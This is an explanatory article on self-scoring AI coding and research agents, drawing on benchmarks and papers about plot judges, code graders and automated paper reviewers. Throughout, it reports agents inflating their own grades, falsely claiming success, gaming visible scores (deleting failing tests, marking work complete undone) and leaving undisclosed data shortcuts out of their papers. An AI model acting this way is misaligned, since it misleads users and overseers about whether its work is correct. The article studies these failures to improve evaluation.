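# How AI coding agents score their own plots and analysis, and why the scores can be wrong

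## What a self-scoring coding agent does

An AI coding agent is a language model that works through tools. It writes a program, runs it, reads the output and revises the program, over many steps and often with nobody watching. People use these agents to analyze data as well as to write software. A scientist might ask for a curve fitted to a folder of measurements, or a company might ask for a chart of sales by region. Many agents also grade their own work. They give a plot a numerical score, check an analysis against a list of criteria, or run tests they wrote themselves, and they use the result to decide what to change, which version to keep and when to stop. When the grade is too high, the agent stops improving the work too soon, and the user receives a wrong chart along with an assurance that it is right.

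### One turn of the loop

The model cannot run anything on its own. A program called a harness gives it the task, runs its code, returns the results and ends the session. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and harness together.

A turn starts with a request, some data files and sometimes a rubric, which is a written list of grading criteria. The model writes code and the harness runs it. If the code crashes, the harness sends the error message back to the model, which tries to fix the code. *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (2026) describes this cycle in a system for exploratory data analysis, where OpenAI's GPT-5.1 writes a plotting script and revises it after each error until it runs or the system reaches a retry limit. This cycle doesn't check whether the chart is right. To check that, GPT-5.1 then compares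 the finished charts with statistics the system computed earlier and decides whether to keep, qualify or reconsider its first interpretation.

Other systems give the figure to a judge model, a language model (or a vision-language model, which can take in images) that grades it. The judge in *Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities* (2025) checks a plot against a rubric and returns either "continue", or "retry" with a list of problems. Some judges return a number instead. In *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025), a model scores each program from 0 to 1. The agent may then write a reflection, a short text on what went wrong in the last attempt and what to change, much as in Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods from 2023. It revises the code and the next turn begins.

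Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a feature in which the user supplies a rubric, the harness starts a grader, and the grader's comments go back to the agent for another attempt. The cycle ends when the grader returns "satisfied" or the agent runs out of attempts, three by default and twenty at most. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* explains a related command that has an evaluator model check the user's condition each time the agent tries to stop. With either feature, a session may have finished because the work passed or only because the budget ran out.

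The harness keeps a transcript, the full record of the agent's messages, actions and tool outputs. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent finishes. A flight-booking agent may report at the end of its transcript that the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, an agent that makes a plot may write "the figure matches the data" in its transcript, but someone still has to check the figure against the data.

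### Where the grade comes from

In the simplest setup, the model grades its own work in the same conversation, with all the reasoning behind that work still in context. Anthropic reported in a March 2026 engineering post on harness design that agents in this setup tend to praise their own work, even when a human can see that it is mediocre.

A system can instead pass the work to another model, or to a fresh copy of the same model that has not seen how the work was produced. The grader in *Define outcomes* has a separate context window (the text available to a model) for this reason. Separation helped a good deal in Anthropic's harness, but the judge was still a language model and tended to be lenient toward language models' output. In early runs it identified real faults, then generated reasons to dismiss them and approved the work. Its prompt had to be corrected several times.

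Both arrangements produce a self-score, which is a grade given by the system that did the work. A grade is a self-score even if the user wrote the rubric, because the system still applies it.

An external score comes from a source that the agent neither wrote nor controls, such as hidden tests, reference results or human experts. To keep its scores external, *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, adds the rubric to the agent's working environment only after the agent has finished, and some tasks include a test that the agent never sees. *SWE-Together* (2026) fixes each task's rubric before the judge sees any solution, so that nobody can tailor the criteria to the work. External scores can also be wrong. *SWE-Together* reports that OpenAI stopped publishing results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of software-repair tasks, after finding that many of the remaining tasks had tests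 that rejected correct solutions or required behaviour that the task description had left vague.

A score that steers an agent while it works also differs from a reward in training. A training reward changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and the change carries over to every later task. A score inside the loop changes only the text in front of the model and the files it keeps. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied agents of this kind, which rewrite a game-playing program and its tests over ten rounds while the model stays the same. A model can learn to chase a score even without training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which feedback loops alone produced that behaviour.

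### Measuring the gap

Write *s* for the self-score and *y* for the external score. The self-assessment gap is

*g* = *s* − *y*

A positive gap means that the system overrates its work, and a negative one that it underrates it.

Suppose a user asks an agent for a bar chart of total March sales at ten shops. To get the shops' names, the agent joins the sales table to a table of shop managers. Six shops changed manager during the year, so they appear twice in that table and the join duplicates their sales. The code runs and produces a chart with a title, units and ten bars, but six bars are twice as tall as they should be. The rubric score is the share of bars that show the correct total. The agent suspects that one bar is too high and gives itself 0.9. A separate script recomputes the totals from the original sales file and finds four bars correct, for a score of 0.4. So *g* = 0.9 − 0.4 =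 0.5. If the harness accepts any score above 0.85, the agent stops here. If the threshold is 0.95, the agent uses its next turn to work on the one bar it suspects, and may well not fix the join.

The subtraction works only when both scores measure the same thing in the same units, and often they don't. Guo and colleagues compared self-scores between 0 and 1 with raw game points. In their Pong runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave itself 1.00 while its final program scored −21, the lowest result the game allows. The self-score was clearly far off, but the difference of 22 is not a meaningful measure of how far. Two scores that both run from 0 to 1 can be just as hard to compare if one grades how clear a chart is and the other measures the share of values that are correct.

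*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) puts both scores on the same scale by design. Agents work against visible tests of single features, hidden tests combine those features, and the gap is the difference between the two pass rates. The benchmark's designers wrote the visible tests, so this gap is closely related to the self-assessment gap but not the same. An agent's stated chance of success is hard to compare with a single pass or fail, but the average over many tasks can be compared with the share that succeeded. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison over 100 coding tasks. Reviewers built on GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI model from December 2025, predicted an average success rate of 73% for patches that the same model had written. The true rate was 35%, so the average gap was 38 percentage points.

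Where no common scale exists, one can count how often the agent accepts wrong work, since this needs only a yes or no from the agent and from whatever checks it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent claims to have finished a task but the state of the system shows it hasn't. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in which coding agents operate personal apps, 75.8% of failures were false successes among agent designs that explicitly signal when they are done. In *RUIBench* (2026), where agents control robots, 82.1% of failed runs by Anthropic's Claude Code and 70.9% of those by OpenAI's Codex ended with the agent claiming success.

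The share of wrong work that a grader accepts differs from the share of accepted work that is wrong. Suppose an agent makes 100 charts, of which 80 are right, and accepts all 80 along with 15 of the 20 wrong ones. It has accepted 75% of the wrong charts, but only about 16% of the charts the user receives (15 of 95) are wrong. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) shows that when a system keeps generating answers until its grader accepts one, the share of delivered answers that are correct approaches the grader's precision, the proportion of accepted work that is right. A grader can avoid every false acceptance by rejecting everything, so reports of these figures should also give the share of good work it rejects.

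Calibration is the other alternative, for systems that state a probability. Of the plots that an agent rates 80% likely to be right, 80% should be right. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure calibration by sorting tasks into bins by stated confidence and finding the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin. They then average the sizes of the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. Because the average ignores the gaps' signs, overrating in one bin cannot cancel underrating in another, as it can in an average of *g*. A perfectly calibrated agent's scores can still be useless for choosing between two plots, as when an agent that is right 35% of the time gives every plot a confidence of 35%. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure separately how often a success gets a higher confidence than a failure.

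### Error, inflation and reward hacking

A gap of 0.5 can come about in several ways, and they call for different remedies.

An agent can give bad work a good score through honest error. It misunderstands the task or the data, carefully does the wrong thing, and then grades the result based on the same misunderstanding. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found this pattern in software repair. When a model failed the same task five times, its wrong patches were nearly identical, which suggests a consistent misreading rather than bad luck. Telling such an agent to grade more strictly would not help much, because the work looks right given how it understood the task.

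Inflated grading means giving a higher grade than the evidence available to the grader supports. *RUIBench* tests for this by showing a fresh judge only the final camera frames that the agent had already received. The judge recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims of success and 80.9% of Codex's. In those cases, the agent had the information it needed to give a lower grade but did not use it.

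Reward hacking means raising the measured score without doing the intended task better. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the scoring rule is flawed, so an agent can satisfy it without achieving its purpose. In the second, the rule is reasonable but the environment has a loophole that lets the agent avoid the task, as when an agent deletes the failing rows from its own test file.

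The gap between an agent's visible score and its true progress can be the same size whether the agent games the score or makes honest mistakes. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) shows this with three scripted runs of one task, in which an agent must match six orders with their delivery records. The agent sees a score equal to the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. In the first run, it works through all six, makes mistakes in three and marks them all complete. In the second, it does three properly and marks the other three complete without doing them. In the third, it does three properly and removes the rest from the list. Every run has a visible score of 1.0 and true progress of 0.5, so the gap is always 0.5. Replaying the recorded actions with the tampering undone separates the honest run from the other two. Restoring the deleted orders or clearing the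 unearned completion marks lowers the visible score to 0.5, while the honest run has nothing to undo and stays at 1.0.

So the diagnosis needs the transcript as well as the scores, and even the transcript may not show why the agent acted as it did. Kezendirane's labels cannot distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) has the same limit with simulated household-style agents that report success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the situation, or they may use the report as a default way to exit. This uncertainty matters when a paper labels its whole gap between visible and hidden test scores "reward hacking", as Zhao and colleagues do. In one of their examples, a C compiler that was really a lookup table of memorised answers passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. But by their own count, deliberate exploits were rare. A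 more typical case was a database program whose features worked one at a time but failed in combination, scoring 100% on the visible tests and 35% on the hidden ones.

### Why analysis code is a hard case

Errors in analysis code are harder to notice than errors in ordinary software, which often show up as a button that does nothing or a page that doesn't load. Almost any table of numbers will go through an average or a regression and produce another number. Often nobody knows the right answer beforehand, since finding it is the reason for the analysis.

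The mistakes can be simple. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) lists a query that groups records by the wrong key, another that omits a required filter, and a third that includes trial accounts even though the written rationale states that they were excluded. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged them without a rule for pairing the rows, so it paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other and produced a well-formed table of 25 rows. They also examined 580 runs that had scored zero with DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that repeatedly verifies its own plans. In 405 of these runs (69.8%), the agent had delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no failure.

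A clean run is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) tested agents on European statistical data under four conditions. In the worst, 46 of the 71 programs that ran gave a wrong answer, and in the best, 18 of 87 did. Fixing crashes helps less than it appears to. In one condition the agents fixed all 20 programs that had crashed, but only 14 of these then gave exactly the right answer, and the other six now failed silently. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) reports 30 silent errors in factory simulations. Checking that the model builds and runs could not catch any of them. Half were the same mistake, counting an operator's break as working time, which put the operator's utilisation at a plausible 0.94 instead of 0.88.

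Plotting the result tends to hide the error further. A plotting library scales its axes to whatever numbers it receives, so a chart in which every value is doubled looks like the correct one until somebody reads the axis. In the invented sales chart, the six doubled bars look like strong March sales at six shops. A judge model that looks at the image can confirm that the labels are legible and the legend is complete, but the duplicated rows are in a table it may never open.

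## How agents score their own research code

An agent that does machine-learning research writes many versions of an experiment and must choose which one to build on, usually without a right answer to compare them with. Some systems have a language model grade each program. Others use measured accuracy, or have a model review a set of finished experiments and pick one.

### A grade from 0 to 1

Agent Laboratory, which Schmidgall and colleagues released in January 2025, is an early system that uses grades. A user supplies a research idea, and two agents, playing a PhD student and a postdoc, agree on a written plan. A module called mle-solver then writes and improves the code for the experiment.

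The solver starts from an empty file and keeps a pool of its best programs so far. At each step it draws one program from the pool at random and changes it with either the EDIT command, which replaces a range of lines, or the REPLACE command, which writes a whole new file. The harness then tries the new program. If the program fails, the model gets three attempts to repair it before the solver moves on to another change.

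A separate model call scores each program that works. The scoring model receives the research plan, the code and the output, and returns a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means the code and output closely match the plan. The solver then writes a reflection on how to raise the score, or on how to fix the error if the program crashed. At each step, the solver tries several changes in parallel, and the best resulting program replaces the lowest-scoring one in the pool.

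This grade measures how faithfully a program follows the plan, not whether the experiment is good. Suppose the plan is to compare two image classifiers on noisy photographs, and the code adds the noise for only one of them. The program runs and prints two accuracies, as the plan required. A scoring model that reads the code closely may detect the mistake, but one that mostly compares the output with the plan will give a high grade, and the agent will look for ways to raise it further in the next reflection. Under this rule, a program that faithfully follows a poor plan deserves a 1. Other agents in the same system wrote the plan, so the grade includes no outside opinion unless a human intervenes.

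Schmidgall and colleagues also ran mle-solver on part of MLE-Bench, a benchmark taken from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model. mle-solver won more medals than three other agents. This is good evidence that the finished programs worked, but it doesn't show whether the grade from 0 to 1 ranks candidate programs correctly.

### Measured accuracy, or a pick from a set

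One of the agents it beat was AIDE, which also searches through possible programs. According to Schmidgall and colleagues, AIDE's developers designed it for Kaggle competitions, and it extracts the accuracy that each program reaches. That number can be wrong, for example if a program computes it on the wrong rows, but a persuasive comment in the code cannot raise it. The drawback is that somebody has to reduce the task to one number beforehand. A Kaggle competition comes with such a number, but it is much less obvious what number an agent should maximise when the research question is whether language models show human-like biases such as anchoring, as one of Agent Laboratory's was.

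The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI and several universities, investigates open questions by building a tree of experiments. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the version researchers usually call v2. Each node in the tree holds an experiment script, its results, its plots and a critique of the code by OpenAI's o3. If the script crashes, or a vision-language model finds problems in the plots, the system marks the experiment as buggy and may try to repair it later. OpenAI's GPT-4o selects which of the non-buggy experiments to develop further, based on factors such as performance metrics, how training progressed and plot quality.

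The search has four stages: a first prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove parts of a method to see which ones matter. At the end of each stage, a model compares the experiments at the tips of the tree and picks one as the starting point for the next stage. The system can therefore rank whole experiments without giving them numerical grades.

The paper appeared in 2026, but its system runs on models from 2024 and 2025. A model's opinion still decides which experiments the system keeps. The system has one useful check that doesn't depend on a model's opinion, which is to repeat experiments with different random seeds and report the mean and spread. This can expose a result that was due to luck, but not a mistake in the code, because every repetition contains the same mistake.

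### Judged quality and measured quality

*MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) compared such opinions with measured results. It used seven research competitions from machine-learning conferences, with problems such as predicting rainfall from satellite data or making a model forget part of what it had learned. Agents could edit only the code for their own method. The evaluation scripts were read-only, and the test data stayed hidden during development. The harness saved each version, chose the one with the best result on a separate development set, and ran only that version on the test set.

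OpenAI's o1 then rated the solutions from 1 to 5 for validity, clarity, rigour, generalisability and innovativeness. Zhang and colleagues computed rank correlations between these ratings and the measured results. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between innovativeness and effectiveness was −0.06.

That number alone would be weak evidence against the ratings, since many original ideas fail, but none of the ratings correlated strongly with the objective measures. Letting o1 read the code made little difference. The agents' solutions often got favourable ratings but generally did worse than the baseline on the objective measures. Even the best agent closed only 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry.

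This is the closest test here to Agent Laboratory's code grade, but o1 rated a description of the idea, with or without the code, and did not receive the output of a run. Agent Laboratory's scoring model does receive the output, which gives it a large advantage because it can read an accuracy of 52%, for example, instead of having to guess it. o1 also dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

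### Scores for the finished paper

Agent Laboratory also grades the papers it writes. Three reviewer agents write reviews in the style of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the PhD-student agent uses their scores to decide whether to finish or redo earlier work. To compare automated reviews with human ones, Schmidgall and colleagues had the system write 15 papers without human help, one for each combination of five questions and three OpenAI models. They recruited 10 PhD students to review three papers each.

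The automated reviewers gave the papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, and the students gave them 3.8 on the same scale, so the self-assessment gap is *g* = 6.1 − 3.8 = 2.3 points. The average accepted NeurIPS paper scores about 5.9. By the automated scores, the typical Agent Laboratory paper was good enough for the conference, but the students' average was about 2 points below that of accepted papers. Clarity showed a similar gap, with 3.6 out of 4 from the automated reviewers and 2.4 from the students.

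The automated reviewers and the students also ranked the models in opposite orders. The automated reviewers scored GPT-4o's papers highest, at 6.2, and o1-preview's lowest, at 5.9, while the students scored o1-preview's highest, at 4.0, and GPT-4o's lowest, at 3.5. With five papers per model, differences this small could easily be noise. Still, the reversal gives no support to the idea that the error is a constant 2.3 points, which would be harmless when the system only needs to choose between papers.

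These tests cover only the paper reviewer, not the grade from 0 to 1 that mle-solver uses for code, which comes from a different prompt and different material.

The result was a surprise because the reviewer had looked reliable before. Agent Laboratory adapted it from the first AI Scientist paper (2024). On 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2022, another leading conference, that reviewer had predicted acceptance decisions with 65% accuracy, compared with 66% for human reviewers. Yamada and colleagues report a similar result for a newer version, in which OpenAI's o4-mini writes five reviews and combines them into a decision. Its balanced accuracy was 69% on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024, and 66% on papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. The human figure, also 66%, comes from an experiment in which NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its 2021 submissions to two separate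 committees, so the human and automated figures are for different papers.

Both findings can be true, because balanced accuracy hides leniency. It is the average of two rates: how often the reviewer accepts papers that the conference accepted, and how often it rejects papers that the conference rejected. The figures from Yamada and colleagues for the 2017–2024 papers break down like this:

| | Agrees with an acceptance | Agrees with a rejection | Balanced accuracy |
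|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer | 83% | 55% | 69% |
| Human reviewers | 48% | 83% | 66% |

The averages are close, but the automated reviewer accepts 45% of the papers it should reject, compared with 17% for the human reviewers. On the 2025 papers, the automated reviewer's rate was 52%.

How much this matters depends on how many of the papers are good. About a third of the ICLR papers in the 2017–2024 sample were accepted, so a lenient reviewer was often right. A batch of AI-written papers may contain far fewer good ones. Suppose 5 papers out of 100 deserve acceptance and the error rates stay the same. The automated reviewer would accept about 4 of those 5, along with 43 of the other 95. Human reviewers would accept about 2 of the 5 and 16 of the 95. The automated reviewer would look much too generous, as it did in Agent Laboratory, even with the same error rates it had on the conference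 papers.

The error rates may also be higher on AI-written papers, because the validation used papers by people. When people write a paper, a full set of sections and a confident account of the results probably go together with careful work. A language model can produce those features even when the experiment was unsound. If the reviewer relies on them, it will overrate AI-written papers by more than the table suggests. This is a guess, but it is a reason to validate the reviewer on AI-written papers as well.

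Human reviewers have scored a few of The AI Scientist's own papers. With the organisers' consent, Yamada and colleagues submitted three to an ICLR 2025 workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. One averaged 6.33, above the workshop's acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short. The team had selected promising outputs by hand at each stage, and judged none of the three good enough for the main conference. But they rely on the automated reviewer's scores to claim that the papers improve with newer models and more computing power. I expect the papers did improve, but these scores are a weak way to measure by how much.

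### Choosing by the test results

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined how Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 choose between experiments. Machine-learning researchers normally train on one part of their data, use a second part (the validation data) to choose between versions, and keep a third (the test data) for a single final measurement. If a researcher tries many versions on the test data and reports the best, the reported accuracy tends to be too high. In both systems, the model that scores the experiments can read the test results.

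To test whether those results affect the choice, Luo and colleagues invented a task that could not have been in any model's training data. A program has to sort strings of coloured shapes into "accept" and "reject" according to a hidden rule, such as that the string has exactly three triangles and its fourth symbol is red. For each system, they collected 20 research projects and took from each project five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order by training, validation and test accuracy.

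They then made a second version of every set with the test results inverted and everything else unchanged, so the candidate with the best training and validation results now had the worst test result, and vice versa. Each system's own scoring model chose from each set ten times, for 200 trials per condition.

| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, inverted | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, inverted |
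|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

In the inverted trials, the top candidate's share fell by almost half in Agent Laboratory and by more than half in The AI Scientist v2, which picked the worst candidate nearly half the time. These shifts indicate that both systems' scoring models used the test results, since a model that ignored them would have chosen the same way in both conditions. The AI Scientist v2 may have shifted more because it compares all five candidates at once, which makes a high test result stand out, while Agent Laboratory grades each one alone. The experiment did not test this explanation. The 200 trials are 20 projects repeated ten times, so they carry less information than 200 separate projects would, but the shifts are large enough that I doubt this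 changes the conclusion.

A sensible person would also distrust a program that did well in validation and badly on the test, so better instructions to the scoring model are probably not the best remedy. The harness can instead withhold the test results until the choice is final, as MLRC-BENCH does.

### What the paper leaves out

Luo and colleagues also checked whether the systems cheat by training on the test data. They secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the validation and test sets, and in half of the runs they did the same to the training set. Since the flips were random, a program that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70% on the test. A much higher score would suggest that it had been trained on the test data.

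They ran each system 20 times and found no such peeking, but they did find some impossible scores with another cause. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three runs and 97.48% in a fourth. In these runs, and in one more, it had used only a sample of the data or made up its own dataset. Agent Laboratory used a subset in one run and synthetic data in another, with a note in its logs that this would make training or prototyping faster. Neither of its papers mentioned the change, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes didn't either.

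These scores looked suspicious only because the researchers knew the highest achievable score. In an ordinary project nobody knows that limit, so a test accuracy of 100% on an easy made-up dataset would look like a great success. Luo and colleagues blame the systems' internal feedback, which seems to favour quick routes to high performance without enforcing the intended procedure. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by running the systems with different feedback.

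The systems also made odd choices before scoring began. When Agent Laboratory had to pick from a list of 20 datasets, it took the first four in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, regardless of how the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly between easy and hard datasets when it had only their names. When the prompt also gave the best known result on each dataset, the share of easy ones rose from 18.0% to 47.1%. When Agent Laboratory had to choose between two equally good metrics, its choice depended heavily on which one the prompt listed first. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system picked metrics to flatter its results. Still, a high score is hard to interpret when the choice of datasets was arbitrary, even if the system calculated the score correctly.

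The AI Scientist's automated reviewer reads only the finished paper, as a PDF, so it has little chance of catching a dataset that the paper doesn't mention. To measure how much the material left out of a paper matters, Luo and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash audit projects for four faults: poor choice of datasets, leaked test data, misused metrics and selection by test results. For each fault, they assembled 100 projects with it and 100 without.

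The auditor was right 51.4% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74.0% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Accuracy improved most for leaked test data, from 45.5% to 80.0%, as one might expect, since that fault is visible in the code. The auditor still raised a false alarm on 30% of the projects without the fault. The researchers had to plant some of the faults by hand, and these may be easier to find than natural ones.

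### Judging proposals before the experiment

An agent that runs its own research also has to decide which experiments are worth running, before there is any code or output to grade. Most of the evidence so far comes from 2024 and 2025 models, but this question has newer results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

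Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher's ranking of the pair 77% of the time.

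The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time. The other models scored too close to 50% to rule out guessing. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and did better when it reasoned for longer. In a harder version, the model scored one proposal at a time from 1 to 5, much as Agent Laboratory's scoring model grades one program at a time. Fable 5 improved from 46% at low effort to 58% at maximum effort in this version.

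Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question in the prompt, even though they were instructed not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs. Agent Laboratory's code grade explicitly rewards a close match to the plan, so it may well encourage the same bias.

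There are good reasons to treat the 60% with caution. With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%, not far from the human estimate. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 gave a considered opinion, because the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. The ten-minute figure is roughly accurate, since the schedule allowed 150 minutes to read and discuss every 15 proposals.

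General ability does not seem to carry over to this task. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although Baig and colleagues place both at the frontier on general agent benchmarks. But TASTE measures how well a model predicts what other researchers will like, and a model that does this poorly could still be good at predicting which experiment will work.

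## How agents judge the plots they make

A harness can show a finished plot to a vision-language model and ask whether it looks right. This can catch errors that don't crash the program.

### A plot loop, step by step

Gandhi, Bolliet and Zubeldia built this idea into cmbagent, the data-analysis system in *Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities*. Some of its agents plan the work, and four others write and run the code. The coding agents have instructions to add visual checks to their figures, such as a theoretical curve drawn over the data or a panel of residuals (the differences between the data and the fitted curve).

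Each new figure sets off these steps:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes a rubric. The entries on clarity, completeness and presentation are always the same, but the entry on scientific accuracy is specific to the figure. It lists features the plot should have, where they should appear, and what a departure would mean.
2. A vision-language model, the Plot Judge, compares the image with the rubric. It knows the goal of the plot but never sees the code.
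3. The judge returns "continue" only if the plot meets every criterion, and otherwise "retry" with a list of problems.
4. After a "retry", another agent, the Plot Debugger, reads the list alongside the code. It looks for root causes and proposes fixes, with line numbers where it can.
5. The coding agents receive the faulty code, the problems and the fixes, and write a new version. The cycle repeats until the plot passes or the system reaches a preset number of rounds.

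The coding agents never see the rubric, which may stop them from writing code to satisfy its wording. However, a problem list that gives the correct position of a peak reveals much the same information.

The demonstration uses the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe. Its temperature varies slightly across the sky, and a power spectrum shows how strong the variation is at each angular scale. Cosmologists label the scales with a number ℓ, where a larger ℓ means a smaller patch of sky. The agents had to compute the spectrum *C*(ℓ) for standard cosmological parameters, using a program called CAMB, and plot it in the usual rescaled form:

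*D*(ℓ) = ℓ(ℓ + 1) / 2π × *C*(ℓ)

The script ran without an error, but the plot was wrong. The CAMB function returned *D*(ℓ), which already includes the factor ℓ(ℓ + 1) / 2π, and line 29 of the script multiplied by that factor again. The extra factor was about 7,700 at ℓ = 220 and about 129,000 at ℓ = 900, so the mistake raised the curve far more on the right than on the left.

The rubric specified a first peak near ℓ = 220, with a height of about 5,600 in the plot's units. The judge reported that the first peak was near ℓ = 900, the curve was orders of magnitude too high, and the later peaks had the wrong relative heights. The debugger traced all three problems to line 29, and the corrected plot passed in the second round.

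This was a good catch, but the error was easy to spot. It distorted the curve beyond recognition, and the curve is so well known in cosmology that a language model can state the positions of its peaks from memory. A bug that moved the peak from 220 to 225 would have been much harder to see. The paper reports no success rate for this correction loop, so it is unclear how often the judge catches a wrong plot or sends back a good one.

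### When the surprise is real

A rubric built from expected results works only if the expectations are right. Relying on them was safe in the example because the agents were plotting a theoretical prediction with fixed parameters. Any departure from the expected plot had to be a mistake, but in measured data an unexpected peak could be a discovery.

The correction loop has no verdict for a true anomaly in the data. The judge would return "retry", and the debugger would look for a fault in code that may have none. The coding agents might then remove the odd points as outliers or smooth the peak away, and the altered plot would pass. GPT-4o is instructed to list only features it is confident about, which reduces the risk a little, but important discoveries often contradict something everybody was confident about. These predictions are inferred from how the loop works, since Gandhi, Bolliet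 and Zubeldia did not run it on data with a true anomaly.

A separate discovery mode handles anomalies. In this mode, the rubric describes patterns worth investigating, and the judge returns "continue" or "explore". If the judge returns "explore", another agent proposes three to five experiments, always including the original analysis, and names one metric for comparing them. The coding agents run all the experiments and plot the results together. The judge then uses the plot and the numbers to pick the best experiment.

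The starting assumption in one example was that a line in a spectrum had the shape of a single bell curve. The judge saw a dip in the middle of the line and a W-shaped pattern in the residuals, and asked for more work. The system then fitted five models and compared them with the Bayesian Information Criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Two models reproduced the dip, and the judge chose the simpler one because the other's extra component did not improve the fit enough to offset the penalty. In the chosen model, which was also the one used to generate the data, gas absorbs part of its own light.

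Someone has to choose the mode before anyone knows whether a strange plot contains a bug or a finding. In discovery mode, the system can mistake a bug for a finding, which is the opposite of the weakness in correction mode. If the doubly scaled spectrum had come up in discovery mode, the system might have proposed several new cosmological models to explain it, when the cause was a bug on line 29. CodeScientist, another research system the paper discusses, relies on a human to verify the results.

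The paper's benchmark tests only discovery mode. It has ten tasks about oscillators, spectral lines, epidemics and the microwave background. In each, the system receives a dataset and a standard model, and succeeds if it finds the better model that generated the data.

| Setup | How the system checks its results | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents alone | No check after the first plot | 0.2–0.3 |
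| Full system, no separate judge | An agent reads printed statistics | 0.4–0.5 |
| Full system, judge without vision | The judge reads printed statistics | 0.5 |
| Full system, judge with vision | The judge also sees the plots | 0.7–0.8 |

The text-only versions often overlooked features that summary statistics can hide, such as a double peak or a regular pattern in the residuals. A picture plausibly helps here, since people plot residuals to spot such features. But the evidence is thin, because each score comes from a single run of ten tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, vision raised the score from 0.5 to 0.8, gaining three tasks and losing none. If vision made no difference and each of those three tasks was equally likely to favour either version, all three would favour vision one time in eight.

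The developers also generated the ten datasets themselves, and the standard model was wrong for all of them. A system that flagged a problem in every plot would lose no points, so the benchmark does little to measure false alarms. In the runs with vision, GPT-4.1 wrote the code while GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the plots, so the results don't show how well a model judges its own plots.

No setup solved the task in which the file was labelled as a temperature spectrum but the numbers came from a polarisation spectrum. Mislabelled columns are common in real data, and even the judges with vision failed to identify this one.

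### Scores that decide when to stop

Plotting agents used visual feedback before cmbagent did. *MatPlotAgent* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that interprets the user's request, writes and debugs the code, and then corrects the draft figure using a multimodal model's comments. *PlotGen* (2025) divides the feedback among three agents, which check the data values, the text labels and the appearance. Its developers report a 10–12% improvement over strong baselines. Separate checks make sense because an attractive layout can offset wrong numbers in a single overall grade.

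Other systems have the judge give a numerical score and set a pass mark. In *CoDA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an evaluator scores the image for qualities such as clarity, accuracy and layout. The agents stop when the score passes 0.85, or after three rounds of refinement. The evaluator receives a summary of the data as well as the image, so it has more information than cmbagent's judge. On MatPlotAgent's benchmark of 100 requests, 99% of CoDA's programs ran and the figures got an average visual score of 79.8%. A language model also gave these visual scores, so they are weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

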